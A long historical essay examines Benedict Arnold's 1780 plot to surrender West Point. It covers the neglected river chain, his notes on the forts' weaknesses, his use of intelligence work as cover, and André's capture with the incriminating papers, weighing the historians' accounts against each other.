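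During the winter of 1779–80 the chain's links and logs lay under snow on the riverbank. When Kościuszko inspected them in spring, several logs were waterlogged and some links had deteriorated. He could not have brought in new logs during the winter, because the river was frozen and horses could not get through the snow. Howe thought the chain "over-rated", but ordered Kościuszko to put it back. The soaked logs could not carry the weight, and the garrison did not get the chain across the river until early April, before anyone had prepared new logs.

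The chain probably had to stop a ship on its own, too. According to *The Great Chain*, a page in the Historical Marker Database, the Americans built a log boom about a hundred yards downstream to take the first impact. Sheffield doubts that the boom was in the water for long, if at all. Three wartime maps show the chain without a boom, and parts of the boom were lying near the river by December 1778.

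Villefranche reported on 21 August that the middle of the chain was sinking because its logs were waterlogged. Arnold passed this on to Pickering two days later, warning that without a quick repair the garrison could raise it only "with great expense of time and trouble". His warning was correct, because each float was carrying about 5,000 pounds and the middle would be harder to lift the lower it sank.

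In his order of 25 August, Arnold said that several pieces of valuable timber intended for the chain had "lately" been used as firewood. Any soldier who did this again would receive fifty lashes without a court-martial. Sheffield places the burning within days of Villefranche's report and leaves open whether Arnold arranged it. But "lately" may mean that the soldiers burned the timber before Villefranche wrote. They had already burned parts of the forts the previous winter, and they still needed fuel for cooking in August. If Arnold had secretly told them to burn the timber, he would have been foolish to threaten them publicly, because they could have repeated his instructions.

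The burned timber suggests that firewood was short at West Point, which gives some support to Arnold's pretext for sending out the woodcutters. It also suggests that the wood they cut was not reaching the garrison fast enough.

Arnold's failure to make repairs is easier to judge because other men did the work soon afterwards. Work on the chain began on 28 October. Workmen attached hogsheads (large barrels) as extra floats, made temporary hitches with three-inch rope, and detached about 34 links from the rest. By 19 November Hugh Hughes, a deputy quartermaster, was congratulating his assistant at West Point on "the resurrection of the chain".

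That emergency repair took about 22 days. Arnold had 33 days between his letter to Pickering and his escape, so he probably had time to do something similar, although the October workmen may have had more help and better supplies. A lasting repair took longer. Hughes's assistant wanted 90 new logs to double the number of floats, and the rebuilt chain did not go back across the river until April 1781. But an honest commander who had just called the chain's condition dangerous would have tried barrels and rope while he waited for logs.

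### The story of the missing link

In a more dramatic version, Arnold had a link taken out of the chain, supposedly for repair, and closed the gap with a rope that would snap when a ship hit it. The story probably first appeared in print in François Barbé-Marbois's *Complot d'Arnold et de Sir Henry Clinton contre les États-Unis d'Amérique*, published in Paris in 1816 and in Robert Walsh's English translation in Philadelphia the next year. Barbé-Marbois was secretary to the French legation in Philadelphia at the time of the treason. He was well placed to hear what people were saying about Arnold, but he was stationed more than a hundred miles from the chain and wrote 36 years later.

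Sparks, in *Life and Treason of Benedict Arnold* (1835), acknowledged his debt to Marbois but did not trust the whole book. He valued what Marbois knew from personal observation, but thought Marbois would have written other parts differently with fuller and more exact materials. Sparks had read Clinton's long report to the British government and the drafts that Arnold left behind. He outlines a surrender plan in which the British were to come up the river while Arnold sent parties of soldiers to distant gorges, supposedly to meet them. The British would then land and reach the fortress by other routes. Sparks does not mention a link being removed from the chain. This does not disprove the story, but a broken chain would have been worth mentioning in an account of how the British were to come up the river.

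The way the chain was built also makes the story unlikely. Its makers had forged the links in sets of about a dozen, joined by shackles called clevises, which workmen could open. They could have separated two sets fairly easily, but to remove a link from the middle of a set, a smith would probably have had to cut it out. Either job required men and boats, in full view of the garrison. Arnold could have told the men that they were making a repair, but after 25 September they would have had every reason to report it.

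Sheffield's account of the later repair suggests a possible origin for the story. Workmen did detach links and use rope that autumn, but they started more than a month after Arnold fled. Someone who heard about the repair could easily have assumed that Arnold had caused the damage and that Washington's men had found it. No document proves that the story began this way, but it would explain why the story includes both a gap and a rope.

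Arnold also had little reason to risk removing a link. According to HMDB, he told the British that a well-loaded ship could break the chain as it was. By late August he knew that the middle of the chain was sinking as well. Encyclopedia.com concludes that he did not dismantle any part of it, because he could get the same result by neglecting the repairs. The August letters support this, and the story of the missing link is probably false.

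Even a sound chain needed guns to protect it. Cubbison (2005), in *The Hudson River Defenses at Fortress West Point, 1778-1783*, points to the sunken timber obstacles that the Americans had placed further up the river, which no shore batteries covered and which the British passed easily in October 1777. Bauman's alarm orders were therefore a serious danger whether or not the chain was in good repair, because they gave the Chain Battery no company of its own.

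### Arnold's description of the forts

Arnold described the defects of the fortifications in two pages that he gave to André. The New York State Archives, which hold the original, identify the handwriting as his. Bolton's *The History of the Several Towns, Manors, and Patents* (1881) printed the text. A marker at Fort Putnam, transcribed in HMDB's *Fort Putnam*, quotes the passage about that fort. The table combines the wording from Bolton and the marker with Hollon's summary. A bombproof is a shelter with a roof thick enough to stop exploding shells.

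| Work | What Arnold told the British |
|---|---|
| Fort Arnold | "Ruinous", unfinished and liable to catch fire |
| Fort Putnam | Stone, needing major repairs; east wall down and being rebuilt; spiked barriers on the west side broken in many places; two bombproofs |
| Fort Webb and Redoubt 3 | Built of fascines and wood; liable to catch fire |
| Fort Wyllys and Redoubt 1 | No bombproofs |
| Redoubt 2 | Very dry wood 3 feet thick; easily set on fire; no bombproofs; no cannon |
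| Redoubt 4 | Wood about 10 feet high, with a stone wall on the west side; no bombproof; two light guns; higher ground 500 yards to the west |
| North Redoubt | Stone to 4 feet, then wood filled with earth; very dry; no ditch; one bombproof; higher ground 500 yards away; attackers could stay under cover to within 20 yards |
| South Redoubt | Much like the North Redoubt; higher ground 600 yards to the east |

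Arnold's descriptions of fire risk were practical advice to an attacker. He wrote that the British could easily burn the North Redoubt with "Faggots diptd in Pitch" (bundles of sticks coated in tar). He was probably right, because the redoubt had burned for most of a night in January and the garrison had struggled to put it out.

Several defects were beyond any commander's power to fix in seven weeks. Hills overlooked Redoubt 4 and the two redoubts across the river. If the British dragged guns or mortars up them, they could fire down on the defenders, who would have little shelter without bombproofs. Arnold also could not replace the wooden walls with stone. Kościuszko had designed the works around the materials and labour he could get, which is partly why the Americans could build so many in two years.

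Other defects match work that the engineers had asked for in July. For example, Gouvion had planned to complete a battery at Redoubt 2, but Arnold's paper describes the redoubt as having no cannon. Hollon concludes that the garrison had not done much of what Gouvion and Kościuszko intended. At the rate work could be done, though, a good deal of it would have been unfinished under an honest commander too.

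Fort Putnam is a more complicated case, because rebuilding a wall from the foundation is proper repair work but leaves that side of the fort open until the masons finish. The wall being rebuilt was on the east side, facing Fort Arnold and the river. Troops coming over the hills from the west would first have met the broken barriers on the west side, which carpenters could probably have mended more quickly. An honest commander might have repaired the west side first, or at least closed the gap in the east with a temporary fence.

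Some of the easiest improvements needed no carpenters or masons. Bolton's text describes the abatis at Redoubt 4 as "slight" and the one at the North Redoubt as "poor". An abatis is a barrier of felled trees with sharpened branches pointing towards the enemy, and soldiers with axes can make one from nearby trees. If Arnold had put some of his 200 woodcutters to work around the redoubts, they could have strengthened these barriers and cut the rest of the same trees into firewood. They might also have cleared some of the cover near the North Redoubt, if it came from trees and brush rather than the shape of the ground.

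Arnold prepared his list of the forts' weaknesses for the enemy, which made every unrepaired defect more dangerous. The list also recorded the shelters and guns the forts did have. An honest commander would have wanted one like it, because an engineer could have used it to plan the autumn's repairs. Even after the plot had failed, Greene, in *Nathanael Greene to George Clinton*, cited what the enemy had learned from Arnold as one reason to hurry the work.

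### The stores and the complaints of shortage

Arnold's handling of the stores made two members of his staff, Colonel Richard Varick and Major David Franks, suspect him of profiteering. Selling supplies from a post that badly needed them would have been a serious offence even for a general loyal to the American cause.

Arnold apparently found the equipment already missing when he checked the storehouses soon after he arrived, so its absence is poor evidence that he stole anything. The suspicion of profiteering is better evidence about his character than about the defences, since it does not show how much food or equipment the garrison lost.

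Encyclopedia.com says Arnold used profiteering as a cover for treason. It may well have worked as one, because officers who thought they had caught him profiteering already had an explanation for his secrecy. It is harder to show that he intended this. He had used his office in Philadelphia for profit before he first approached the British, when he had no treason to hide, and he probably kept doing so for the money.

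Arnold's complaints of shortages were better cover because they were true. His letters were unlikely to surprise American officers, who had been hearing of shortages at West Point since McDougall's warning the previous November. They might have questioned a report that everything was going well.

Arnold used the same facts with the British, reporting that the militia was badly supplied and the fortress therefore easier to take. Because the shortage was real, he could cite it both to ask the Americans for help and to make West Point more attractive to the enemy, and he gained nothing by ending it while he was in command.

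Hollon thinks the new engineer, the smaller garrison and the lack of supplies gave Arnold a ready excuse for slow progress. The excuse was fair for the gun platforms, which required carpenters, and for Fort Arnold, which needed far more work than he could have finished by September. It was much weaker for the abatis, which needed only axes and labour. It also fails for the chain, unless West Point had run out of the barrels and rope needed to repair it.

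## Contact with the enemy explained as intelligence work

To sell West Point, Arnold had to write to British officers and eventually meet one of them. Most American officers would have had to explain doing either, but Arnold could point to Washington's order to gather intelligence.

Commanders near the British lines routinely did this sort of work. They paid agents, kept the agents' names secret, and wrote passes so that their own guards would let them through. They also sent and received flags of truce, white flags that let a boat or messenger cross between the armies for a stated, lawful purpose such as delivering letters. According to Sparks, newspapers were often exchanged between New York and West Point this way.

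Washington ran agents himself. On 16 September, while Arnold was arranging to meet André, Washington wrote to Major Benjamin Tallmadge, the head of his secret service, about an agent he called only "C-- junior". The man had asked about his prospects. Washington would not give a definite answer, but promised to recommend him for public employment if he stayed faithful and the war went well. An honest officer's secret letters might therefore contain false names and talk of rewards, just as Arnold's did.

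As commander, Arnold could send flags of truce, but only for a proper purpose, which did not include giving away his own fortress. The *Proceedings of a Board of General Officers Respecting Major John Andre* (1780), published by Congress, includes a letter Arnold wrote after his escape, in which he insisted that he had had "an undoubted right" to send a flag for André because he was in command at the time. Washington told Sir Henry Clinton that André's errand was "very foreign to the objects of flags of truce". Arnold more or less conceded the deception on 1 October, when he wrote that he had given his go-between permission to carry letters as "a blind to the spy boats", meaning the American guard boats, whose crews could check his signature but not his purpose.

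### Lafayette's spies and Joshua Hett Smith

Arnold's first known attempt to use this authority failed. The Marquis de Lafayette, a French volunteer who commanded the American light infantry, paid for his own spies in New York. As Arnold was leaving the army for the Highlands, he told Lafayette that the spies' reports might travel faster by way of West Point, and asked for their names and addresses. Lafayette refused because he had promised not to reveal them to anyone. Sparks does not say who told him this. Since he also describes how Lafayette later interpreted the request, the story probably came from Lafayette, many years afterwards.

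Arnold's stated reason for wanting the names of Lafayette's spies in New York was sensible, because West Point did have regular contact with the city by water. But he could have offered to forward sealed reports without knowing who had sent them. With the names, he could have betrayed the spies to Clinton. He also had reason to fear them, because a spy in New York might hear that an American general was writing to British headquarters. Lafayette protected his agents by following an ordinary rule of secrecy, without needing to suspect Arnold.

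Within days of reaching his new headquarters, Arnold also asked Washington for a map of the country between West Point and New York, especially the east side of the river. Mark connects the request with an escape route. Mark may be right, but Arnold had cavalry and militia on that side, and an honest commander would have wanted the same map.

Arnold also got help from Joshua Hett Smith, a lawyer who lived about two and a half miles from King's Ferry. While commanding West Point, Robert Howe had employed Smith to get intelligence from New York, and he recommended Smith to Arnold when he handed over the post. Smith was useful because he knew people of all ranks and lived at the edge of the American posts.

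Officers disagreed about Smith's loyalty. His brother William was the royal chief justice of New York and had gone over to the British. Lamb thought Joshua was a Tory, or Loyalist, and would not visit him, although their wives were related. Arnold's staff disliked Smith. But Abbatt (1899), in *The Crisis of the Revolution*, also collects evidence in his favour. In July 1776 Smith was one of thirteen men who stopped a British landing party from carrying off stores at Haverstraw. In the summer of 1780 he lent the quartermaster at Stony Point a thousand dollars to ship army supplies. Howe and Henry Knox, the head of the American artillery, later testified for him.

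An honest commander could reasonably have employed Smith on Howe's word, and Arnold began by using him much as Howe had. He had Smith watch the river and gather news, and gave him written permission to pass the guards at any time. Then he told Smith he was expecting a man from New York with very important intelligence, and might need help bringing him secretly through the lines.

### The letter that reached Parsons

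On 30 August Arnold answered the British offer in a letter to André, writing as a merchant named "Gustavus" to another called "John Anderson". He hoped they could soon meet and settle the "commercial plan". He wanted Anderson to come with full authority from his "house", so that both sides would understand the risks and profits of the partnership. He added that a profit could be made "with ready money".

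The letter, as Sparks quotes it, reads more like bargaining than the final acceptance of Clinton's terms that Emerging Revolutionary War describes. Arnold was ready to go ahead but was still asking for more. Referring to himself in the third person, he wrote that he still thought his first proposal "by no means unreasonable" and expected Anderson to agree to it when they talked.

The letter never reached New York. The courier became suspicious and on 10 September took it to his neighbour, General Samuel Parsons of Connecticut. Parsons read about markets, speculators and a Mr Moore, and decided it was nothing to worry about. Arnold and André disguised their handwriting, and neither "Gustavus" nor "Moore" would have meant anything to him. At the end of the month, Parsons sat on the board that examined André.

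Arnold had written again on 3 September. This time he sent the letter with Mary McCarthy, the wife of a British soldier captured at Saratoga, and she delivered it. A British soldier's wife had an obvious reason to go to a British-held city, so her journey needed less explaining than most.

### Orders to expect "John Anderson"

Both sides wanted a meeting. Arnold wanted to settle his payment in person. Clinton wanted proof that his correspondent was really the general commanding at West Point, and an agreed plan that would protect his troops from a "counterplot". He had good reason to be careful, because an American officer trying to lure the British up the river would have sent much the same letters as Arnold. Mark argues that Clinton should still have treated this security as a preference rather than a requirement, since he already knew that the fortress was weak.

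Arnold first planned to receive André at an American outpost by passing him off as an American agent. Colonel Elisha Sheldon, whose dragoons watched the country east of the Hudson, had his quarters at Salem. Arnold told him to expect a person from New York who might open an important new source of intelligence. Sheldon was to treat the visitor politely and send word to headquarters. Arnold then wrote to André that if he could reach the outposts above White Plains, Sheldon would protect him.

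André would not come that way, and on 7 September he wrote to Sheldon as John Anderson, proposing to meet "Mr. G" at Dobbs Ferry under a flag at noon on the 11th. If he could not get permission, he wrote, the officer commanding the escort could speak for him, and no distinction need be made between the two men. André expected Sheldon to pass the letter to Arnold, who would understand that André himself would be there, perhaps as the officer.

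This letter nearly spoiled Arnold's cover story. Sheldon had never heard of John Anderson, because Arnold had told him to expect a visitor but had not given the name. It was also odd for a secret American agent to come out of New York with a British escort. Sheldon sent the letter to Arnold on 9 September and said he was too ill to go to Dobbs Ferry.

Arnold replied the next day that he had written to Anderson cautiously, under the name Gustavus, in case the enemy got hold of the letter. He agreed that parts of Anderson's answer were mysterious, and said he would go to the ferry himself. If Anderson came to the outposts instead, Sheldon was to send him on with two or three horsemen, and to come with him if Sheldon was well enough.

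Arnold even asked Sheldon to show the letters to Parsons, who would soon be taking command of troops nearby. He evidently did not know that a letter signed "Gustavus" was reaching Parsons that same day. If Parsons had seen both, he could have worked out that the merchant "Gustavus" was Arnold. He would also have had an innocent explanation, since Arnold had just said he used the name to protect an agent. But Parsons might still have asked why the commander of West Point was discussing a partnership and ready money with that agent. Sparks does not say whether Sheldon showed Parsons the letters.

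An honest commander might well have hidden an agent's business from the officer receiving him, but would more likely have given that officer the agent's name so that the guards could recognise the right man. Arnold corrected this omission when he later wrote to Tallmadge, who was at North Castle, one of the most advanced American posts. He told Tallmadge that if a John Anderson arrived there, he should send him to headquarters at once with two dragoons. Tallmadge handled secret agents for Washington, so he was used to such arrangements.

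### The British boats at Dobbs Ferry

Arnold spent the night of 10 September at Smith's house and went down the river towards Dobbs Ferry in his barge the next morning. André had come with Colonel Beverley Robinson, a Loyalist whose confiscated house Arnold was using as his headquarters. Before Arnold could reach them, British gunboats opened fire, chased him and nearly captured him. He landed on the west bank and stayed by the ferry until night, but the meeting never took place.

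The British had kept the plot secret from their own sailors. In *Arnold's Plan*, Elliot, the royal lieutenant governor of New York, blamed this secrecy for the failure. He wrote that the officers in the plot had nobody to trust, so they could not stop the *Vulture*, a British warship on the river, from sending her boats up at the wrong time. His account dates from a few weeks later and draws partly on what Arnold had told the British. Sparks suggests that the British may also have expected Arnold to come under a flag of truce, which he apparently did not do.

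Many people had seen the barge go down the river, so Arnold wrote to Washington from Dobbs Ferry that same day. He filled most of the letter with other business, then mentioned that he had come to arrange signals in case the enemy came up the river, to give the guard boats new instructions, and to have a beacon set up on a hill about five miles below King's Ferry. A good commander would have wanted all of these and might have arranged them in person. The British fire probably helped Arnold too, because it made it seem unlikely that he had come to meet them.

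A few days later he wrote to André again, warning him to tell Sheldon nothing more. "I have no confidant," he wrote, adding that he had already made one too many. He promised to have a trustworthy person at Dobbs Ferry on the night of 20 September to take André to a safe place. He wanted André to come in disguise.

### Robinson's letter and Washington's advice

Before this letter reached New York, Clinton had sent Robinson up the river in the *Vulture* to make contact easier. Robinson pretended to believe that General Israel Putnam was still in the Highlands and wrote to ask him for a private interview. He enclosed the request in a letter to Arnold, asking Arnold for an interview instead if Putnam had gone. He did not state his business openly, but everyone could assume he wanted back the house and land that New York State had taken from him.

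According to Mark, the letter arrived under a flag of truce during a dinner at Arnold's headquarters on 17 September. Sparks puts its arrival a day later. In both accounts, Arnold told Lamb about it, and Lamb objected that a Loyalist's property was not the army's concern.

On 18 September Washington crossed the Hudson at King's Ferry on his way to meet the French commanders at Hartford. Arnold took him across in his own barge. Washington studied the *Vulture*, which was in plain sight, through his glass. Lafayette joked that Arnold, "since you have a correspondence with the enemy", should find out what had become of a French squadron that everyone was waiting for. He meant the newspapers and flags of truce. Arnold sharply asked what he meant, then recovered himself. The officers recalled this after they learned of the treason, so they may have exaggerated his reaction.

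Arnold showed Robinson's letter to Washington, either that day or the next morning. According to Mark, historians variously place this at Smith's house, on the barge, or in Peekskill, where the party spent the night. Washington advised Arnold not to see Robinson, saying that the meeting would make some people suspicious and that only the state's civil government could deal with the property. Abbatt adds that Washington said Arnold could send a trustworthy representative if he chose. If Abbatt is right, Washington gave Arnold more freedom than Sparks's version suggests.

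Asking for advice made Arnold appear to have nothing to hide. But keeping quiet about the letter would have been much more dangerous than showing it, because Lamb and the other guests knew about it and, according to Sparks, Washington had already heard that it had come under a flag of truce. Washington later told the French minister, Luzerne, "I had no more suspicion of Arnold at the time than of myself."

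Encyclopedia.com describes a scheme from late August in which Robinson would ask to discuss his property and André would come with him. Washington's advice ruled out that meeting, so Arnold would have to see André secretly.

But he could still answer Robinson, and now he could do so in Washington's name. On 19 September he sent an officer to the *Vulture* in a flag boat with a letter saying that he had consulted the commander-in-chief, who disapproved of the interview. Following Washington's advice required nothing more than this refusal, but Arnold enclosed a second, sealed letter. It told Robinson that he would send someone to Dobbs Ferry or the *Vulture* on the night of the 20th with a boat and a flag, and asked that the ship stay where she was. He also enclosed a copy of his earlier letter to André.

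In a postscript Arnold wrote that he expected Washington to stay at his headquarters on Saturday night, the 23rd, and would put any proposal to him then. The postscript made the letter look like official business. The British also learned from it where Washington would be sleeping, although that does not prove they planned to capture him there. Clinton had the letters that night, and André left New York the next morning.

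### The night of 21–22 September

Clinton had told André to stay in uniform, keep out of the American posts and carry no papers. André reached the *Vulture* at seven in the evening on 20 September, expecting Arnold to come aboard. He waited all night, but nobody came.

Arnold had meant to send Smith. He had persuaded Smith to lend his house for the meeting and take his family to Fishkill, out of the way. But Smith apparently could not get a boat, and his tenant Samuel Colquhoun refused to row because he feared the American guard boats. Smith sent Colquhoun to ride all night and tell Arnold. André wrote to Clinton that he would stay on board and pretend to be ill, since a third unexplained trip up the river would certainly arouse suspicion.

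André used a real dispute about a flag of truce to let Arnold know he was aboard the *Vulture*. The ship had sent a boat to answer what looked like a white flag on the shore, and hidden Americans had fired on it. Her captain, Andrew Sutherland, had good reason to complain, and on 21 September André wrote out the complaint for him and signed it as his secretary, "John Anderson". Colonel Livingston, who commanded at Verplanck's Point, handed the letter to Arnold, who recognised the writing.

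Arnold found a boat himself and had it taken to a creek near Smith's house. Livingston believed that Smith was gathering intelligence for the general and had told the guard boat crews to let him pass. Smith had agreed with them on the password "Congress".

That evening Colquhoun refused again. He said he had been up all night on Smith's errand and did not want to be caught by the guard boats. He offered to go in daylight the next morning with a flag, which was how an honest officer would normally have sent for someone who had come to discuss private property. Arnold said the morning would be too late.

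Arnold told Colquhoun that the officers already knew about the meeting, and that he wanted to fetch the man at night only to keep the local people from talking. This was a reasonable argument for protecting a secret agent. Colquhoun went to get his brother Joseph, and the two agreed not to go. Arnold appealed to their patriotism and, when that failed, threatened to arrest them as enemies of the American cause, so they gave in. He promised each of them fifty pounds of flour, which they never received.

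The brothers set off with Smith after eleven o'clock, with sheepskin around the oars to muffle them. Smith carried two passes. One was for taking private letters to Dobbs Ferry under a flag of truce, which would explain a boat on the river. The other allowed Smith, John Anderson and two servants to pass the guards near King's Ferry, which would get André past the sentries on land. But a boat under a flag of truce had no reason to muffle its oars, and André later told the board that this one had carried no flag.

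Smith also had a letter in which Arnold took for granted that Robinson would propose nothing "that is not for the interest of the United States". Sparks thinks Arnold wrote this in case someone searched Smith, and perhaps also to deceive Smith, which would have been unnecessary if Smith had known about the treason. A court-martial that lasted nearly a month did not find Smith guilty, and Arnold declared him innocent. Arnold's word is weak evidence, because he also declared his wife innocent, and she had helped with the correspondence. Smith may well have believed that he was bringing in an informer, though he had reason to wonder why Arnold needed so much secrecy.

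On board the *Vulture*, Robinson told Smith that he was unwell and that Mr Anderson would go in his place. Elliot says Robinson stayed behind because his name was not on the pass. André put a blue greatcoat over his uniform and got into the boat. Sutherland offered an armed boat to tow them, but André and Smith declined.

They landed below a hill called the Long Clove, about six miles south of Stony Point. Arnold was waiting among the trees. He sent Smith back to the boat, where the brothers had fallen asleep, and talked to André alone until about four in the morning, when Smith warned them that it would soon be light.

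André did not return to the ship, and the accounts disagree about why. Smith wrote in his published narrative that Arnold pressed the boatmen to row back and they refused because of the late hour. At Smith's trial, one boatman testified that Smith never mentioned going back, while his brother said that Smith asked him and did not insist when he refused. Sparks concludes that André stayed because he and Arnold had not finished. The boatmen spoke much closer to the event, but they had an interest in avoiding blame. Arnold had brought a spare horse, so he had at least allowed for a longer talk.

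André rode with Arnold towards Smith's house. On the way an American sentry challenged them, and André realised he was inside the American lines, where Clinton had told him not to go. They reached the house at dawn and finished their business upstairs.

### What they probably agreed

No one else heard the conversation, and Sparks admits that the details "have never been fully brought to light". Some parts of the plan are much better supported than others.

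| Part of the plan | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton would pay £20,000 for the fortress and its garrison | The secret letters of July | Documented |
| British troops would go up the Hudson, using an expedition to the Chesapeake as cover | Clinton's letter to the government, quoted by Sparks | Documented |
| André would take papers on West Point to New York | List in the *Proceedings*; André admitted having them | Documented |
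| Arnold and André fixed a day for the attack | Sparks, who says only that "it is understood" | Inferred |
| Arnold would send the garrison into the hills in small parties | Sparks, without a named document | Inferred |
| Arnold would resist briefly, then surrender | Mark, following a history of 1852 | Inferred |

Clinton's preparations were well advanced. He had meant to wait until the Americans and French were moving against New York and had filled West Point with supplies. Then Admiral Sir George Rodney arrived with a British fleet in mid-September, and Clinton, thinking Washington would probably give up the attack, chose to act at once. Everyone expected him to send an expedition to the Chesapeake, so he could put troops on ships without anyone guessing where they were going.

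The papers would have helped the British prepare an assault. Arnold gave André the alarm orders, counts of men, notes on the forts, a list of the guns and a copy of what Washington had laid before a council of war on 6 September. But the board's list of the papers includes no plan of attack. If Arnold and André settled a date or a landing place, they probably did it by word of mouth.

The surrender plan that Sparks outlines fits what Arnold had already done to the garrison, since it would have split the defenders into groups too small to fight effectively. Arnold could also have given a good reason for sending parties into the hills, because the British had come that way in 1777. A loyal commander would have guarded the passes too, but he would have kept enough men to hold the works and recalled the rest once he knew where the enemy had landed.

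The scheme had a drawback for Clinton, who was paying for about 3,000 prisoners. Men scattered through the hills could not defend West Point, but some could have escaped. Arnold could have handed over more of them by keeping them in the forts and surrendering after a show of resistance, but his officers would then have had a better chance to refuse. Elliot wrote that the plan would have given the British all the forts and "half the army". He was either exaggerating or counting on capturing many more troops than Arnold had at West Point.

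Arnold left for his headquarters before ten on the morning of 22 September. André stayed at Smith's house with the papers. Arnold had also written him a pass to White Plains or beyond, stating that John Anderson was on "public business".

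## The capture of John André and Arnold's escape

Just after André reached Smith's house at dawn on 22 September, he heard cannon firing down the river. Colonel Livingston's men were shooting at the *Vulture*, the ship André expected to take him back to New York.

Hollon says Livingston had watched the ship at anchor for nearly a week and decided that morning to drive her off. According to Sparks, messengers had told him she was within range of the shore, and people nearby feared that men from her boats would land and rob them. The gunners hit her several times. She seemed for a while to be on fire, and dropped down the river out of range while André watched from an upstairs window.

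Hollon gives the firing on the *Vulture* as the reason André had to return by land. The guns probably contributed, but the ship was back in her old position by evening, and André had to wait for dark in any case. The main reason was that he had no crew to row him. Arnold had left that morning without settling how André would travel, and had given Smith one pass for the river and another for the road. Towards sunset André found that Smith had not spoken to the boatmen and refused to go out again. Smith blamed his ague, a recurring fever. Because Smith then rode for several hours in the dark, Sparks did not believe this excuse and suspected that the firing had frightened him.

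The change of route made the papers much more dangerous to carry. Arnold had made André put them between his stockings and his feet, and asked him to destroy them if anything went wrong. André answered that in the boat he would have them tied to a stone with string, ready to sink, but he had no such plan for the road. He could have memorized the main points and burned the papers at Smith's house, but he left them in his stockings.

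Arnold had also persuaded André to wear civilian clothes if he went by land. Smith lent André a coat, believing Arnold's story that "Anderson" was a vain civilian who had borrowed his British uniform from an officer. By evening André had broken all three of Clinton's instructions, which were to stay in uniform, keep out of American posts and carry no papers.

### The ride to Tarrytown

André, Smith and Smith's servant crossed the Hudson at King's Ferry at dusk. Smith joked with people he knew, shared a bowl of punch at a tent near the ferry, and called on Livingston, who invited him to supper. André rode on past Livingston's camp.

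Between eight and nine that night, about eight miles further on, a patrol under Captain Boyd stopped them. Boyd took their pass to a lighted house to read it. It was genuine, so he did not search them, but he kept asking why they were travelling so close to the enemy in the dark. Smith said they were gathering intelligence for Arnold. Boyd warned him that the Cow-boys were out, and Smith decided to stop at a nearby farmhouse, though André wanted to keep going.

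The Cow-boys were raiders on the British side who stole cattle and drove them to New York. The Skinners claimed to support the American cause but robbed both sides. Both groups operated in the "neutral ground," nearly thirty miles of Westchester County farmland between the armies.

In the morning Smith left André a little short of Pine's Bridge, on the Croton River, and turned back. Smith dined with Arnold that day and told him where he had left "Anderson", which seemed to please Arnold. Smith expected André to go by way of White Plains, but André turned towards the Hudson and took the Tarrytown road. Boyd had called that road dangerous because the "Lower Party", another name for the Cow-boys, had been raiding along it. Sparks thinks this attracted André, who would have been safe with them.

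Boyd had only read a pass and advised two travellers to wait for daylight. But if they had ridden through the night, André would probably have been well past Tarrytown before anyone was waiting there.

### The arrest and search

Seven armed men had gone out to watch the road and stop suspicious travellers or cattle on their way to New York. In an account printed in Simms's *History of Schoharie County*, one of them says he was standing at a door in Salem on the afternoon of 22 September when six men with guns came by. They said they were going to Tarrytown, and he fetched his gun and joined them. The next morning four of the party kept watch from a hill. The other three, John Paulding, David Williams and Isaac Van Wart, hid in bushes beside the road about half a mile north of Tarrytown.

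Paulding and Williams testified about the capture eleven days later, at Smith's court-martial. They had let several people they knew go by. Between nine and ten o'clock they saw a well-dressed stranger in boots, and Paulding stepped out and aimed his gun at him. André said he hoped they belonged to his party. Paulding asked which party, and André said the Lower Party. When Paulding said they did, André told him he was a British officer on particular business and took out his watch to prove it.

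Paulding ordered André to dismount. André gave a kind of laugh, brought out Arnold's pass, and said that stopping him would delay the general's business. Paulding told the court that he would have accepted the pass and let André go if André had not already called himself a British officer.

Worcester Art Museum's *Thomas Sully* offers an explanation for André's mistake. Paulding had recently escaped from a British prison in New York and was supposedly wearing a coat borrowed from a Hessian, one of the German soldiers in British service. Paulding does not mention the coat in the testimony that Sparks prints. Even without the coat, André had reason to expect friends on that road, but he could have shown the pass first and waited to see how the men reacted.

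The men led André into the bushes and made him undress. They found nothing in his clothes or the first boot, but then found three papers at the bottom of his stocking and three more in the other. Paulding looked at them and said André was a spy. Williams asked whether he would give them his horse, his watch and a hundred guineas to let him go. André agreed, and offered any sum of money or quantity of dry goods they wanted. Paulding replied that he would not let him go for ten thousand guineas. They took him to North Castle, the nearest American post, where Lieutenant Colonel John Jameson was in command.

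### The papers

The *Proceedings of a Board of General Officers* lists the six hidden papers and the pass that André had carried openly.

| Paper | What it revealed |
|---|---|
| Artillery orders, 5 September | Where the gunners would go in an alarm, and which batteries might have no crew at first |
| Estimate of the forces, 13 September | How many men Arnold had, where they were, and how many militia were away from the fortress |
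| Estimate of the men needed | How many men a full defence required, from which the British could work out the shortage |
| Return of ordnance, 5 September | The guns in each fort, redoubt and battery |
| Remarks on the works | How each fort was built, its weak points and which ones would burn |
| Statement to the council of war, 6 September | The state of the army, with hints about the rest of the campaign |
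| Pass for "John Anderson" | André's false name and Arnold's authority for the journey |

The first five papers concerned West Point, but the council paper could have helped Clinton against the whole Continental Army. Washington had sent it to Arnold only a few days earlier to ask for his opinion.

Washington and Sparks both say that these papers were in Arnold's own hand, and Sparks adds that Arnold had not disguised his handwriting as he had in his secret letters. The artillery orders were signed by Bauman, and the New York State Archives describe the return of ordnance as signed by him too, so Arnold may have copied the signatures along with the text. Jameson knew Arnold's handwriting well and recognised it.

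The New York State Archives also have a list of addresses found on André, which the board did not include. According to New York Archives' *Boot Papers* (2024), a document from his footwear names two American double agents, Elijah Hunter and Luther Kennicutt. Arnold may therefore have been betraying Washington's spies as well as West Point.

### Jameson's two messages

Jameson sent the papers to Washington, who was on his way back from Hartford, and sent André under guard to Arnold. In a note sent with André, Jameson wrote that the prisoner had a pass in Arnold's name and papers "of a very dangerous tendency", which had gone to Washington. If Arnold was guilty, he would learn from it that he had to escape and roughly how long he had.

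Jameson later gave two reasons for his conduct. He thought the British might have staged the affair to destroy American confidence in Arnold. He also did not know that the *Vulture* was up the river, and assumed that Arnold could not reach the enemy without passing American outposts. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since Jameson would have had little cause to consider how Arnold might flee if he had really believed him innocent. Washington attributed Jameson's conduct to "egregious folly, or bewildered conception".

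Jameson followed ordinary procedure in reporting the prisoner to Arnold, the general in command, and Arnold had told both Sheldon and Tallmadge to send a man named John Anderson to headquarters. The papers contained no plan of attack, so Jameson had to infer treason from military returns. He sent the papers to Washington rather than Arnold, so Arnold could not suppress them.

Major Tallmadge returned to North Castle that evening and objected. In *Memoir of Col. Benjamin Tallmadge* he writes that he proposed a measure, which he "will not further disclose", and offered to take full responsibility for it, but Jameson thought it too dangerous. Sparks reports that Tallmadge declared his suspicions of Arnold and offered to act on them. Jameson reluctantly agreed to bring André back but insisted on letting the note go on to Arnold.

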